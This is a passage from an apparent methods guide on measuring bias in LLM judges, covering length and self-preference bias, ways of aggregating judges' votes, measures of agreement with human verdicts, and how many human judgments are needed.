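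The remedy is simply to remove the names. But a judge that doesn't see a name still sees how the answer is written.

### Lengthening or restyling an answer

In this test, the tester rewrites an answer to be longer or more decorated without changing its content, and the judge scores both versions. A language model can do the rewriting, but someone should check that it has not added information or mistakes.

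*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) ran a test of this kind on a panel of small models, using answers that GPT-4 had altered. Adding emojis or decorative formatting changed the panel's average score by 0.51 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and adding a fake citation changed it by 0.33. These figures average the size of the changes without their direction, so they don't show whether scores rose or fell, and part of the change may be random variation between runs. An evaluator who wants to know what the judge favours should keep the sign of each change and also score some unaltered answers twice.

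A fake citation should never raise a score, so if adding one does, we can call that a fault without asking people for their opinion. We can also do this when a judge accepts an answer with no content. When Zhao and colleagues submitted "Thought process:" as a complete answer and supplied the correct answer for reference, the panel accepted it as correct by majority vote 67% of the time. It is harder to say whether a higher score for adding emojis is a fault, because some readers like them.

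Researchers sometimes skip the rewriting and check whether longer answers win more often. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and rank all eight answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list. But longer answers may contain more useful information, and completeness was one of the five criteria that the judges applied. The figure therefore combines the judges' reactions to length and to content, which a rewriting test can separate.

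### How much of a length preference to remove

Suppose the judges give the new version a 60% win rate, its answers are 100 words longer on average, and a rewriting test shows that 100 extra words add 12 points to a version's win rate. One could subtract those 12 points to get a length-controlled win rate of 48%. Length-controlled scoring does roughly this. It fits a model that predicts the judge's verdict from the two systems and the difference in length, then reports the predicted win rate for answers of equal length.

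Whether 48% is closer to the truth depends on the customers. Let β_J be the number of points that 100 extra words add to the judges' win rate, β_H the number they add to the human win rate, and ℓ the extra length in hundreds of words. If judges and customers differ only in how they respond to length, the directional gap is

Δ = (β_J − β_H) × ℓ

Length control subtracts β_J × ℓ, which leaves an error of −β_H × ℓ. With β_J = 12 and ℓ = 1, the possibilities include these:

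| Points that 100 extra words add for customers | Human win rate | Error of the raw 60% | Error of the length-controlled 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12 | 60% | 0 | −12 |
| +8 | 56% | +4 | −8 |
| +2 | 50% | +10 | −2 |
| 0 | 48% | +12 | 0 |
| −5 | 43% | +17 | +5 |

The +12 row is World A from the previous section, and the +2 row is World B. In this example, length control improves the estimate if customers respond to length less than half as strongly as the judges, and makes it worse if they respond more strongly than that. β_H can't be estimated from the judges' verdicts, so the company has to measure how people respond to length and compare that with how the judges respond. The same problem arises with tone, formatting and any other feature that people may reasonably care about.

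### Comparing judges on their own answers

A judge that often prefers its own answers may simply write good ones. Ansari and colleagues therefore kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. They took 620 questions that American physicians had submitted to a medical search service and collected answers from eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. The same eight models then ranked the answers to each question from 1 (best) to 8, in random order and without names. For each answer, the measure is

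Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A positive value means a judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight judges had positive values, averaging 1.22 places. The ranks below follow from the bias and win rates that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Judge | Its average rank for its own answers | Other judges' average rank for them | Answer Rank Bias | Share of rival answers it placed below its own |
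|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column alone would be misleading. Opus placed its own answers above almost every rival's, but the other judges also rated them highly. Qwen 3.5 122B usually placed its own answers below its rivals', but higher than the other judges placed them.

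Scores can also mislead about whether a judge favors its own answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge scores every answer strictly. Ranks and pairwise verdicts avoid the problem because they don't depend on how strictly a judge scores.

The judges were biased even when they could not see which model had written each answer. When Ansari and colleagues showed them the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The bias also remained when the five criteria were removed from the prompt, at 1.26 places on 100 questions. The judges seem to respond to something in the text, perhaps its style or the kind of evidence it uses.

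Newer models from the same company may behave differently. In Popov's 90 texts with neutral filenames, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon favoured texts from their own families by 0.34 and 0.55 points out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower than expected.

Answer Rank Bias uses other LLM judges as its reference, so it can't detect a preference that all of them share. If all eight favour long answers equally, that preference affects both terms in the formula and cancels out. The measure also doesn't show which side is wrong, since a model might rank its own answer highly for a merit the others overlook. Ansari and colleagues planned to compare the rankings with physicians' judgments but had not finished that review. A judge that moves its own answer up the list also pushes the other answers down. If it pushes them down evenly, this displacement accounts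 for about an eighth of the 1.22-place bias.

As a precaution, researchers can exclude a judge from any comparison that includes a system from the same company. This can remove many comparisons when a few companies made most of the systems. In Han and Kim's data, it would have removed between 31% and 63% of the comparisons, depending on the judge.

### Repeating the comparison with another company's judge

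An evaluator can also repeat the whole comparison with a judge from a different company and accept the result only if both judges favour the same system. Han and Kim tested this in a preregistered study, which means that they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. (They later dropped one of six planned judges, for what they describe as logistical reasons, after seeing some of those results.)

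They used the 23 pairs of systems for which human votes showed a statistically significant winner. A judge counted as reaching a conclusion on a pair if the win rate based on its verdicts differed significantly from one half.

| Source of the conclusion | Conclusions reached on 23 pairs | Conclusions matching the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
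| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions were right, compared with 90% of the conclusions two judges agreed on. The whole improvement came from discarding Luna's mistakes, and the evaluator was left with conclusions on only 8 of the 23 pairs. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite brought no improvement, because both were wrong about the same pair. Without human votes, an evaluator who sees two judges agree can't tell whether a second judge has helped remove mistakes or shares them. A second judge is useful mainly for exposing a bad one, because frequent disagreement means at least one of the two is unreliable.

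Han and Kim also measured how often Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the human vote. This happened on 15.8% of the 2,351 comparisons where none of them declared a tie. If their disagreements were independent, the expected rate would be 3.5%, the product of their individual disagreement rates.

This overlap could come from shared bias or from voters' individual tastes, because each comparison had only one human vote. If 15.8% of voters held a minority opinion, three judges that always chose the answer most people prefer would all disagree with the vote 15.8% of the time without any bias. Han and Kim say that their data can't separate the two explanations, but they found signs that individual tastes explain a good part of the overlap. The three judges shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 pairs, where individual tastes largely average out, and they went against the vote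 together less often when the human winner was clearer.

Han and Kim cite a larger analysis, by the company behind Chatbot Arena, that has the same difficulty. When twelve judges all chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Several human votes on each comparison would show how much of the remaining 39.4% comes from differences between people.

### Inferring the truth from the votes

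Some statistical methods try to estimate the correct answers and the judges' accuracy together, from votes alone. The classic one is Dawid–Skene, published in 1979. It can start by treating the majority vote as the truth and estimating each judge's error rates against it. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

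Dawid–Skene assumes that the judges' votes are independent once the true answer is fixed. It therefore attributes any agreement beyond chance to the true answer, so it counts a shared preference for long answers as accuracy.

Fitting the Dawid–Skene model to the company's votes gives an estimated win rate of 58.5% for the new version, with each judge right 91.5% of the time when the new version is better and 84.4% of the time when the old one is. These estimates exactly reproduce how many requests got three, two, one or no votes for the new version, so checking the fit would not reveal an error. But the true win rate is 60% in World A and 50% in World B. In World B, when customers prefer the old version, the judges agree with them only 66% of the time.

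Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, allow the judges to depend on one another. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives every pair of judges a coupling:

P(J | Y = y) ∝ exp( Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k )

Here Y is the true label and J_j is judge j's vote, each either 0 or 1. The number h_j describes how readily judge j votes 1, and W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote 1 together for reasons other than the label. The second sum runs over all pairs of judges, and both h_j and W_jk may depend on y. The model can therefore give less weight to agreement between two judges that nearly always vote together.

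With ten judges and no human labels used in the fitting, the better of two Ising models was right on 91.2% of relevance judgments, 79.2% of toxicity judgments and 80.6% of summary checks. A weighted majority vote that assumed the judges were independent scored much lower, at 82.0%, 69.4% and 73.7%. On all three tasks, people had largely settled what counts as correct.

To interpret the result as quality, however, an evaluator must assume that the hidden label Y represents quality once the couplings account for the judges' other reasons to agree. Balasubramanian and colleagues also discuss a related model with a shared hidden factor, such as a common preference for length. This model assumes that the factor is independent of the true label. That assumption fails if better answers tend to be longer, as they often do.

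Three judges are also too few to fit even the simpler Ising model, which uses the same couplings for both labels. That model has ten unknown quantities, but the eight possible vote patterns provide only seven independent frequencies, so many different solutions would fit the company's votes equally well.

CARE, a method from Zhao and colleagues, looks for several hidden influences on judges' scores at once, including quality and confounders such as length. One version, CARE-SVD, starts from the correlations among the judges' scores. It separates direct links between particular judges from factors that affect many of them, then treats the strongest shared factor as quality and uses it to weight the scores.

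CARE-SVD explicitly assumes that quality causes more shared variation in the scores than anything else does. This is plausible when some answers are good and others terrible. It's much less plausible when a company compares two versions of the same assistant, whose answers may be almost equally good but differ clearly in length. The factor that CARE-SVD treats as quality could then be length. The method also can't detect a bias that adds the same amount to the new version's lead on every request, because adding a constant doesn't change correlations. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor represents quality.

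On votes from Chatbot Arena, CARE-SVD matched the human choice 58.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for Dawid–Skene and 51.7% for a majority vote. On SHP, another set of human preferences, CARE-SVD matched only 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for the majority vote and 69.5% for a second version, CARE-Tensor. One or the other version gave the best result on five of six human-preference datasets, but an evaluator would need human labels to know which version to use.

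### Limiting the effect of measured biases

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) limits how far a bias can move the published scores, without trying to recover the truth.

The procedure starts with a perturbation test. The evaluator alters answers at random in some way that should not matter, such as their formatting, and records how far the judge's scores move. The root-mean-square size of this movement, across all the scores taken together, is the sensitivity S. The evaluator then pulls every score towards a central value, keeping only a fraction α of its distance from the centre, and adds a small amount of random noise. The guarantee is

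Pr( change in the published scores > τ ) ≤ δ

where τ is the largest change the evaluator will tolerate and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. With the failure probability split evenly between the perturbation and the noise, the procedure requires

τ > α × S × √(2/δ)

Suppose S is 0.5 and the evaluator wants a tolerance of 0.5 with a 1% failure probability. The square root is then 14.1, so α must be below 0.07, which shrinks a 2-point difference between two answers to less than 0.15.

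Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot requests. At a failure probability of 1%, the adjusted results kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. (They give the tolerance as 0.5 in the summary of their results but as 0.05 in the list of settings.)

High correlation is to be expected, because pulling all scores towards the same centre doesn't change their order. The noise can obscure a narrow lead, but it favours neither system. In World B, where customers like both versions equally, the new version would therefore still tend to score higher than the old one, but by a smaller margin. The guarantee limits how much reformatting the answers would change the scores, not how far the judge's preferences are from the customers'. Feuer and colleagues don't claim that the adjusted scores are accurate.

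The guarantee can extend to biases nobody has measured, but only if their sensitivity is no larger than the value used in the calculation. The evaluator should therefore use the largest measured sensitivity. Feuer and colleagues describe that option, but their experiments used the root-mean-square average, which is lower than the largest value whenever the sensitivities differ. For example, measured sensitivities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 average 0.56. A calculation based on 0.56 would not cover an unmeasured bias with a sensitivity of 0.8, or even the measured one with a sensitivity of 0.9.

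Perturbation tests can't confirm that every unknown bias is smaller than the largest one measured, because they only cover changes that someone has thought of and can make without altering the content. For example, a condolence letter's formatting is easy to change on its own, but changing its warmth would also change what the letter says.

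## Which measure of disagreement to use

Checking whether a panel shares people's preferences requires comparing the panel's verdicts with human ones. Several measures can express the result, and the most common one can look acceptable even when the panel and the people favour different systems.

In another invented example, three LLM judges compare systems A and B on 2,000 requests, and the majority prefers A on 58% of them. The 95% interval runs from 55.8% to 60.2%, so A seems to have won clearly. People then judge a random 300 of these comparisons without knowing which system wrote which answer or how the LLM judges voted. Each of the 300 gets one human verdict, and none is a tie.

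| | People choose A | People choose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel chooses A | 120 | 54 | 174 (58%) |
| Panel chooses B | 24 | 102 | 126 (42%) |
| Total | 144 (48%) | 156 (52%) | 300 |

The panel prefers A on 58% of the sample, exactly as on the full set. A real sample would match only roughly.

### Five measures from four counts

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
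| Agreement rate | (120 + 102) / 300 | 74% | How often do the panel and a person choose the same answer? |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.74 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497) | 0.48 | How far does their agreement exceed chance? |
| Disagreement rate, d | (54 + 24) / 300 | 26% | How often do they choose differently? |
| Directional gap, Δ | (54 − 24) / 300 | +10 points | How far does the panel overstate A's win rate? |
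| McNemar's test | (54 − 24) / √(54 + 24) | z = 3.4 | Could chance explain the imbalance between 54 and 24? |

The 0.497 in the second row is the expected agreement if the panel and the people chose independently, each at their own overall rate (0.58 × 0.48 + 0.42 × 0.52).

Someone who wants to know which system people prefer needs the directional gap and its margin of error. To get the margin, score each comparison +1 if only the panel chose A, −1 if only the person did, and 0 if they agreed. The average of these scores is Δ and the average of their squares is d, so their variance is d − Δ². The standard error is therefore

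√((d − Δ²) / n) = √((0.26 − 0.01) / 300) = 0.029

and the 95% interval is 10 ± 5.7 points, or about 4.3 to 15.7. (If there are ties, each verdict counts as 1, ½ or 0, and the same method works on the differences.) The disagreement rate matters here mainly because it determines how precisely a given number of comparisons can measure the gap.

McNemar's test uses only the 78 disagreements. If each were equally likely to go either way, about 39 would favour A, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The actual count, 54, is 3.4 standard deviations higher, and a gap that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand samples.

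The test doesn't measure the size of the gap. In a sample of 30,000 comparisons, 1,150 disagreements in one direction and 1,000 in the other would give nearly the same z, 3.2, for a gap of only half a point. In a sample of 40, a split of 8 against 4 gives a z of only 1.2, although the estimated gap is again 10 points. The interval for that gap runs from −7 to +27 points, so a finding of "no significant bias" would not rule out a large one.

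### How the same agreement rate can mean two different things

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that many studies treat the judge as one more annotator and report how often it agrees with people. That rate can hide a systematic preference. Here the agreement rate is 74%, but the panel prefers A on 58% of the comparisons, while people prefer A on only 48%. The interval for the human figure runs from 42% to 54%, so the sample doesn't establish that B is better. It does show that much of the panel's clear win for A comes from a preference that people don't share.

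Now suppose the 78 disagreements had split evenly.

| | Panel in the example | Panel with balanced disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A, person B | 54 | 39 |
| Panel B, person A | 24 | 39 |
| Agreement rate | 74% | 74% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Panel's win rate for A | 58% | 58% |
| Human win rate for A | 48% | 58% |
| Directional gap | +10 points | 0 |

The second panel is wrong as often as the first, but its win rate is right. Kappa is still slightly higher for the first panel. When the panel and the people choose A at different rates, they agree less often by chance, so the same 74% agreement gives a slightly higher kappa.

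If an evaluator published only the panel's 58% and the 74% agreement, readers could not work out the human win rate. It would be 32% if all 78 disagreements favoured A and 84% if they all favoured B. A higher agreement rate narrows this range but can still leave room for a wrong conclusion. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, compared its LLM judge with human labels on 300 answers and found 92.67% agreement. If the judge's errors on the other 22 answers had all gone the same way, they would have shifted the share marked correct by 7.3 points. *AMA-Bench* also published the table of counts behind the percentage, so readers can check which way the errors went. Every human check should include this table, because all five measures can be calculated from its four counts.

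When disagreements balance out, they leave the overall win rate accurate only for the current mix of requests. The panel might favour A on billing questions and B on complaints, and its win rate would then differ from the human one again if the mix changed. About a quarter of its verdicts would also still differ from the human ones, which matters to a team that uses individual verdicts as preference data.

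For judges that give scores instead of choosing between answers, researchers often report a correlation. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) lists four common coefficients and describes the practice of accepting a judge once its coefficient passes a threshold. Two of the four, Spearman's and Kendall's, depend only on the order of the scores, so they would not change if the judge added 20 points to every score.

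The average signed difference between judge and human scores shows such a shift. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared the scores two small open models gave 300 answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the average of nine human annotators. LLaMA-3-8B missed the human score by 27.7 points on average, mostly by scoring too high, and its average signed difference was +23.0 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 18.6 and +9.5.

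All of these answers came from one weak model, GPT-2. A judge that added 23 points to each of two systems' scores would not change their order. An evaluator should compute the signed difference for each system separately, because the judge favours one system over the other only if those differences are unequal.

### Finding the features behind the gap

If there is a gap, the evaluator can look for what the panel favors that people don't. This involves measuring features of the answers, such as length, bold text or the number of lists, and using a regression to estimate how strongly each feature is associated with a vote for A. Fitting the regression separately to the panel's choices and the human choices gives two coefficients for each feature to compare.

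Suppose A's answers in the 300 comparisons are 80 words longer on average, and two linear regressions on length give these results:

| | A's win rate at equal length | Points per 100 extra words | A's win rate with 80 extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 46% | 15 | 58% |
| People | 44% | 5 | 48% |
| Difference | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The panel and the people both respond to length, but the panel responds three times as strongly. This difference accounts for 8 of the 10 points in the gap (10 × 0.8). The other 2 points come from something else or from chance. The coefficients are uncertain. If the length difference varies between comparisons with a standard deviation of 100 words, a sample of 300 comparisons would estimate the 10 in the last row to within about 5.5 points. Adding more features usually widens the margins of error, especially when the features occur together, as length and lists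 often do.

Maia Polo and colleagues use a single model instead of two regressions. They assume that an answer has a hidden human score Z_h and that the judge's score is

Z_l = β × Z_h + γ × X

where X stands for the measured features and γ for the extra weight that the judge gives them compared with people. To estimate γ, they first work out how likely the judge is to give each possible verdict, either from the model's own probabilities or by asking it 50 times. They convert these probabilities into the score Z_l, then fit the human verdicts to Z_l and the features together. If two answers have the same judge score and people still tend to prefer the longer one, length gets a negative γ, because people value it more than the judge does.

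They applied this to six judges, using 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 2,780 rated answers from BigGen Bench. They began with 47 features and merged the strongly correlated ones. On Chatbot Arena, three features had a significant coefficient for every judge.

| Feature | Range of γ across six judges | Who values it more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 to −2.05 | People |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 to −1.27 | People |
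| Bold text | +0.25 to +0.77 | Judges |

The length result goes against the common belief that judges overrate long answers. It also held on BigGen Bench for all six judges. For such judges, length-controlled scoring would make the win rate less accurate. The six judges' coefficients were broadly similar, which Maia Polo and colleagues suggest may be due to shared training data and methods. The differences were not significant on technical questions, though there were fewer of those to analyse.

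These coefficients describe associations, and the one for length may be partly an artefact. The formula for Z_l has no term for random error by the judge. If a judge overlooks some of what makes an answer good, and good answers tend to be longer, then length will help predict the human verdict even if nobody cares about length itself. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that unmeasured features can distort the results. An evaluator who suspects a particular feature can use a rewriting test to check whether it affects the judge's verdicts.

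### The alternative annotator test

Researchers sometimes want a yes-or-no answer to whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and, in their experience, 50 to 100 items. Several people must judge the same items, so the single verdicts in the example above would not be enough. For pairwise verdicts, the test works as follows.

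1. Set one annotator aside, say Ana. For each comparison, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the LLM judge and the share who agree with Ana.
2. Count the comparisons on which the judge's share is at least as high as Ana's, and those on which Ana's is at least as high as the judge's. Equal shares count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Ana's result, because human verdicts cost more. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test then shows whether the judge's result is significantly higher than Ana's reduced one.
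4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the judge has the higher share on 20 of 100 comparisons, Ana has it on another 20, and they are equal on the remaining 60. Each scores 0.80. With an allowance ε of 0.2, the judge comfortably passes the test against Ana (t = −3.1), but with 0.1 it narrowly fails (t = −1.6). So the judge can pass without being better than Ana, and the choice of ε can decide the outcome.

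Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. All the models they tried on the dataset of skin lesion images passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

A judge can pass this test and still have a large directional gap. Suppose most people prefer A on 50 of 100 comparisons and B on the other 50. Three annotators each depart from the popular choice on 20 comparisons, independently of one another and 10 times in each direction. The judge also departs from it on 20, but always in favour of A. On average, the judge agrees with the annotators as often as they agree with one another, so it will usually pass, even with an allowance of 0.1. Yet A's win rate is 70% under the judge and 50% under the annotators.

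The test also gives a perfect score to any judge that always sides with the majority, as Calderon and colleagues prove. Suppose 70% of people prefer A's answer on every request. A's human win rate is 70%, but this judge would report 100%. It would be a good choice for someone who needs the most popular verdict on each request, but its estimate of the win rate would be 30 points too high.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that doesn't require the same people to judge every item. It draws three human verdicts for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether disagreement within the group rises by more than a small margin, 10% by default. Because the result depends on agreement, it still doesn't show which system the LLM's errors favour. Omar and colleagues also point out that the test can't detect errors that the LLM and the annotators share.

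The result also depends on the annotators' demographic group. Four models passed the test on a set of conversations rated for safety. When Omar and colleagues repeated it within each of 13 demographic groups of annotators, only one model passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### Do judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other?

This claim goes back to the 2023 result by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 agreed with experts slightly more often (85%) than the experts agreed with one another (81%). The comparison was fair in that both figures measure agreement between individual judges. Each is the probability that GPT-4 and a random expert, or two random experts, agree on a randomly chosen question. But the answers to the 80 questions came from six models as unequal as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, so many pairs of answers probably had an obvious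 winner. Pairs from two versions of the same assistant would have an obvious winner less often.

Later results depend heavily on the task. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 items with three human labels each. The annotators agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.80, and 27 of the judges reached the top tier for human-like agreement. Omar and colleagues tested 18 newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. With their standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. Every model they tried passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed when judging persuasiveness.

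On most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, human agreement was below 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Matching such low agreement means little. In their simulations, even a model that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they recommend running the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

Many studies compare how often the judge agrees with the majority of several people to how often individuals agree with each other. This makes the judge look better than it is, because a majority is less erratic than one person and so easier to agree with. Suppose 70% of people prefer the same answer on every comparison, and the judge behaves like one more person drawn from that group. The judge would agree with the group's majority 70% of the time, while two people picked at random would agree with each other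 only 58% of the time.

| Reference | How often the judge agrees with it |
|---|---|
| One person | 58% |
| Majority of 3 people | 61% |
| Majority of 9 people | 66% |
| Majority of a very large group | 70% |

If two people each independently pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of comparisons (0.7² + 0.3²). A study with nine such annotators could report that the judge agrees with the human majority on 66% of comparisons and that humans agree with each other on only 58%, even though the judge is no better than any of them. A fair comparison would also measure each annotator against the majority of the others.

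The alternative annotator test holds the judge and the annotators to the same standard. On the questions from the 2023 study, neither GPT-4o nor any of the other five models passed, even with an allowance of 0.2. GPT-4o failed despite matching the majority verdict on 68% of comparisons, with ties as a third option. Experts matched one another on 66%, so by the usual reading GPT-4o had reached human level. Failing the test doesn't prove that the models were worse than the experts, because on average only two experts had judged each comparison, and a test with so few verdicts can easily miss a judge that is good enough.

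Even a fair comparison between individuals would not show which way the disagreements go. Suppose two people would also agree on 74% of the comparisons between systems A and B, as the panel and a person do. If both people are drawn at random from the same group, their disagreements are equally likely to go either way and cancel out over many comparisons. The panel's disagreements with people, by contrast, split 54 to 24.

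## How many human judgments are needed

The 300 human verdicts in the example were enough to detect a 10-point gap between the panel and people. With only 60, McNemar's test would have missed a gap that large about two-thirds of the time. Researchers should therefore calculate how many verdicts they need before anyone starts judging, but they seldom do. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of human evaluation in papers on long-form text generation, found no paper in which researchers had calculated the sample size from the effect they wanted to detect.

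### Detecting a directional gap

The calculation needs a target for statistical power, which is the probability that the test detects a gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of detecting a gap when none exists.

The estimated gap has a standard error of roughly √(d/n), where d is the disagreement rate and n the number of comparisons. To be significant at the 5% level, the estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But estimates scatter around the true gap, Δ, so if Δ lay exactly on that threshold, half of them would fall short. For 80% to clear it, Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out:

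Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n)

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 × d / Δ²

| True gap | d = 0.20 | d = 0.30 | d = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 37 | 57 | 77 |
| 10 points | 155 | 234 | 312 |
| 5 points | 626 | 940 | 1,254 |

The table uses a slightly more exact version, (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))² / Δ². Medical researchers use the same formula when they give two tests to the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. The number of comparisons needed quadruples when the gap halves and doubles when the disagreement rate doubles.

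A small pilot with human judges gives a rough value for d. If the panel and people disagree on 15 of 50 comparisons, d is probably between 0.17 and 0.43, so detecting a 10-point gap would take between 135 and 335 comparisons. Planning for the higher figure is safer. The pilot would estimate Δ only to within about 15 points, so the evaluator should instead set Δ to the smallest gap that would change the decision.

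The free program G*Power does this calculation too. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* describes the settings, which include the disagreement rate and an odds ratio, here the number of disagreements in one direction divided by the number in the other. With d = 0.30 and a 10-point gap, 20% of comparisons go one way and 10% the other, so the ratio is 2. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact conditional and continuity-corrected versions of the McNemar test have considerably less power than the plain version used here.

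A sample that is too small also exaggerates the gaps it detects. With 60 comparisons and the example's 26% disagreement rate, an estimate has to reach about 13 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, every significant estimate in the right direction will overstate it.

### What 150 comparisons can detect

By the same formula, the smallest gap that a sample of n comparisons will reliably detect is 2.80 × √(d/n). With d = 0.30, that is about 15 points for 100 comparisons and 12.5 points for 150. Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100 items for their test of whether an LLM can replace an annotator, because models that pass with 300 items usually pass with about 100. A sample of 100 is adequate for that test but would miss many gaps large enough to reverse a ranking.

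Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained a small language model using scores that other language models helped to produce. To see whether the improvement would show up outside their automatic benchmarks, they had four LLM judges and three non-expert humans compare 150 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer from the trained model and one from the original, and the judges didn't know which was which.

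| Majority verdict of | Trained model wins | Ties | Trained model loses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four LLM judges | 95 | 35 | 20 | 75% |
| Three people | 76 | 61 | 13 | 71% |

People clearly preferred the trained model, by 76 to 13. It is much less certain that the LLM judges overstated its lead. The estimated gap is 4 points, but readers can't calculate its exact margin of error because Weng and colleagues do not report how the two sets of verdicts overlapped. The 95% interval would run from about 1 to 7 points if the verdicts overlapped as much as the totals allow, and from −4 to 12 if they were unrelated. The 12.5-point figure does not apply directly because ties make many of the differences half as large. Part of the gap may come from majority voting, since the average win rates were only 1.8 points apart, at 72.1% across individual LLM judges and 70.3% across individual people.

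Weng and colleagues used 150 pairs, which was plenty because they only wanted to check the direction of their results. They state that they did not intend this as a statistically powered evaluation.

### Establishing which system people prefer

Finding out whether people prefer either system requires a separate calculation, which uses only the human verdicts. If p is the true human win rate and there are no ties, the variance of a single verdict is close to 0.25, and the same reasoning as before gives

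n ≈ 7.85 × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)² ≈ 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

| True human win rate | Comparisons for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

In the example with systems A and B, people chose A on 48% of the 300 comparisons. If that is the true rate, establishing that people prefer B would take about 4,900 comparisons, although 300 were enough to show that the panel overstates A's win rate.

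Combining human labels with the judge's can sometimes reduce the number of human labels needed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) estimates that when the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.4, each human label combined this way is worth about 1.5 human labels used alone.

### How close real systems are

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied this calculation to existing collections of human votes, excluding ties. Lee aimed for 90% power, which raises the constant in the formula from 1.96 to 2.63. The table shows the margin (how far the human win rate is from 50%) for pairs of models from Chatbot Arena and from MT-Bench, the fixed set of questions that Zheng and colleagues gave to experts.

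| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin | 32 points | 29 points |
| Votes needed at that margin | 26 | 32 |
| Pairs with a margin of 10 points or less | 6 | 3 |
| Median margin among those pairs | 7.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Votes needed at that margin | 506 | 1,878 |

Developers usually choose between models that are closer in quality than the typical pair here, which looks easy to separate. The MT-Bench models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker systems. For Chatbot Arena, Lee included only pairs with at least 200 decisive votes and notes that pairs with a clear winner were more likely to collect that many. Someone comparing two versions of the same assistant should expect a margin closer to those in the lower half of the table.

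The number of votes needed for the closest pairs is uncertain because the data contain so few of them. A tenth of the Arena pairs had a margin below 8.2 points, but Lee's 95% interval for that cutoff runs from 5.7 to 18.6 points. An evaluator would need about 800 votes for a margin of 5.7 points and about 76 for a margin of 18.6.

Close comparisons also occur outside chat. Lee found margins of 10 points or less in 14% of 5,016 image comparisons and in 41% of 66 pairs of coding models, even though people voting on code could run the programs. But some of these estimates rest on as few as 10 votes, so chance will have moved many pairs into or out of the close group.

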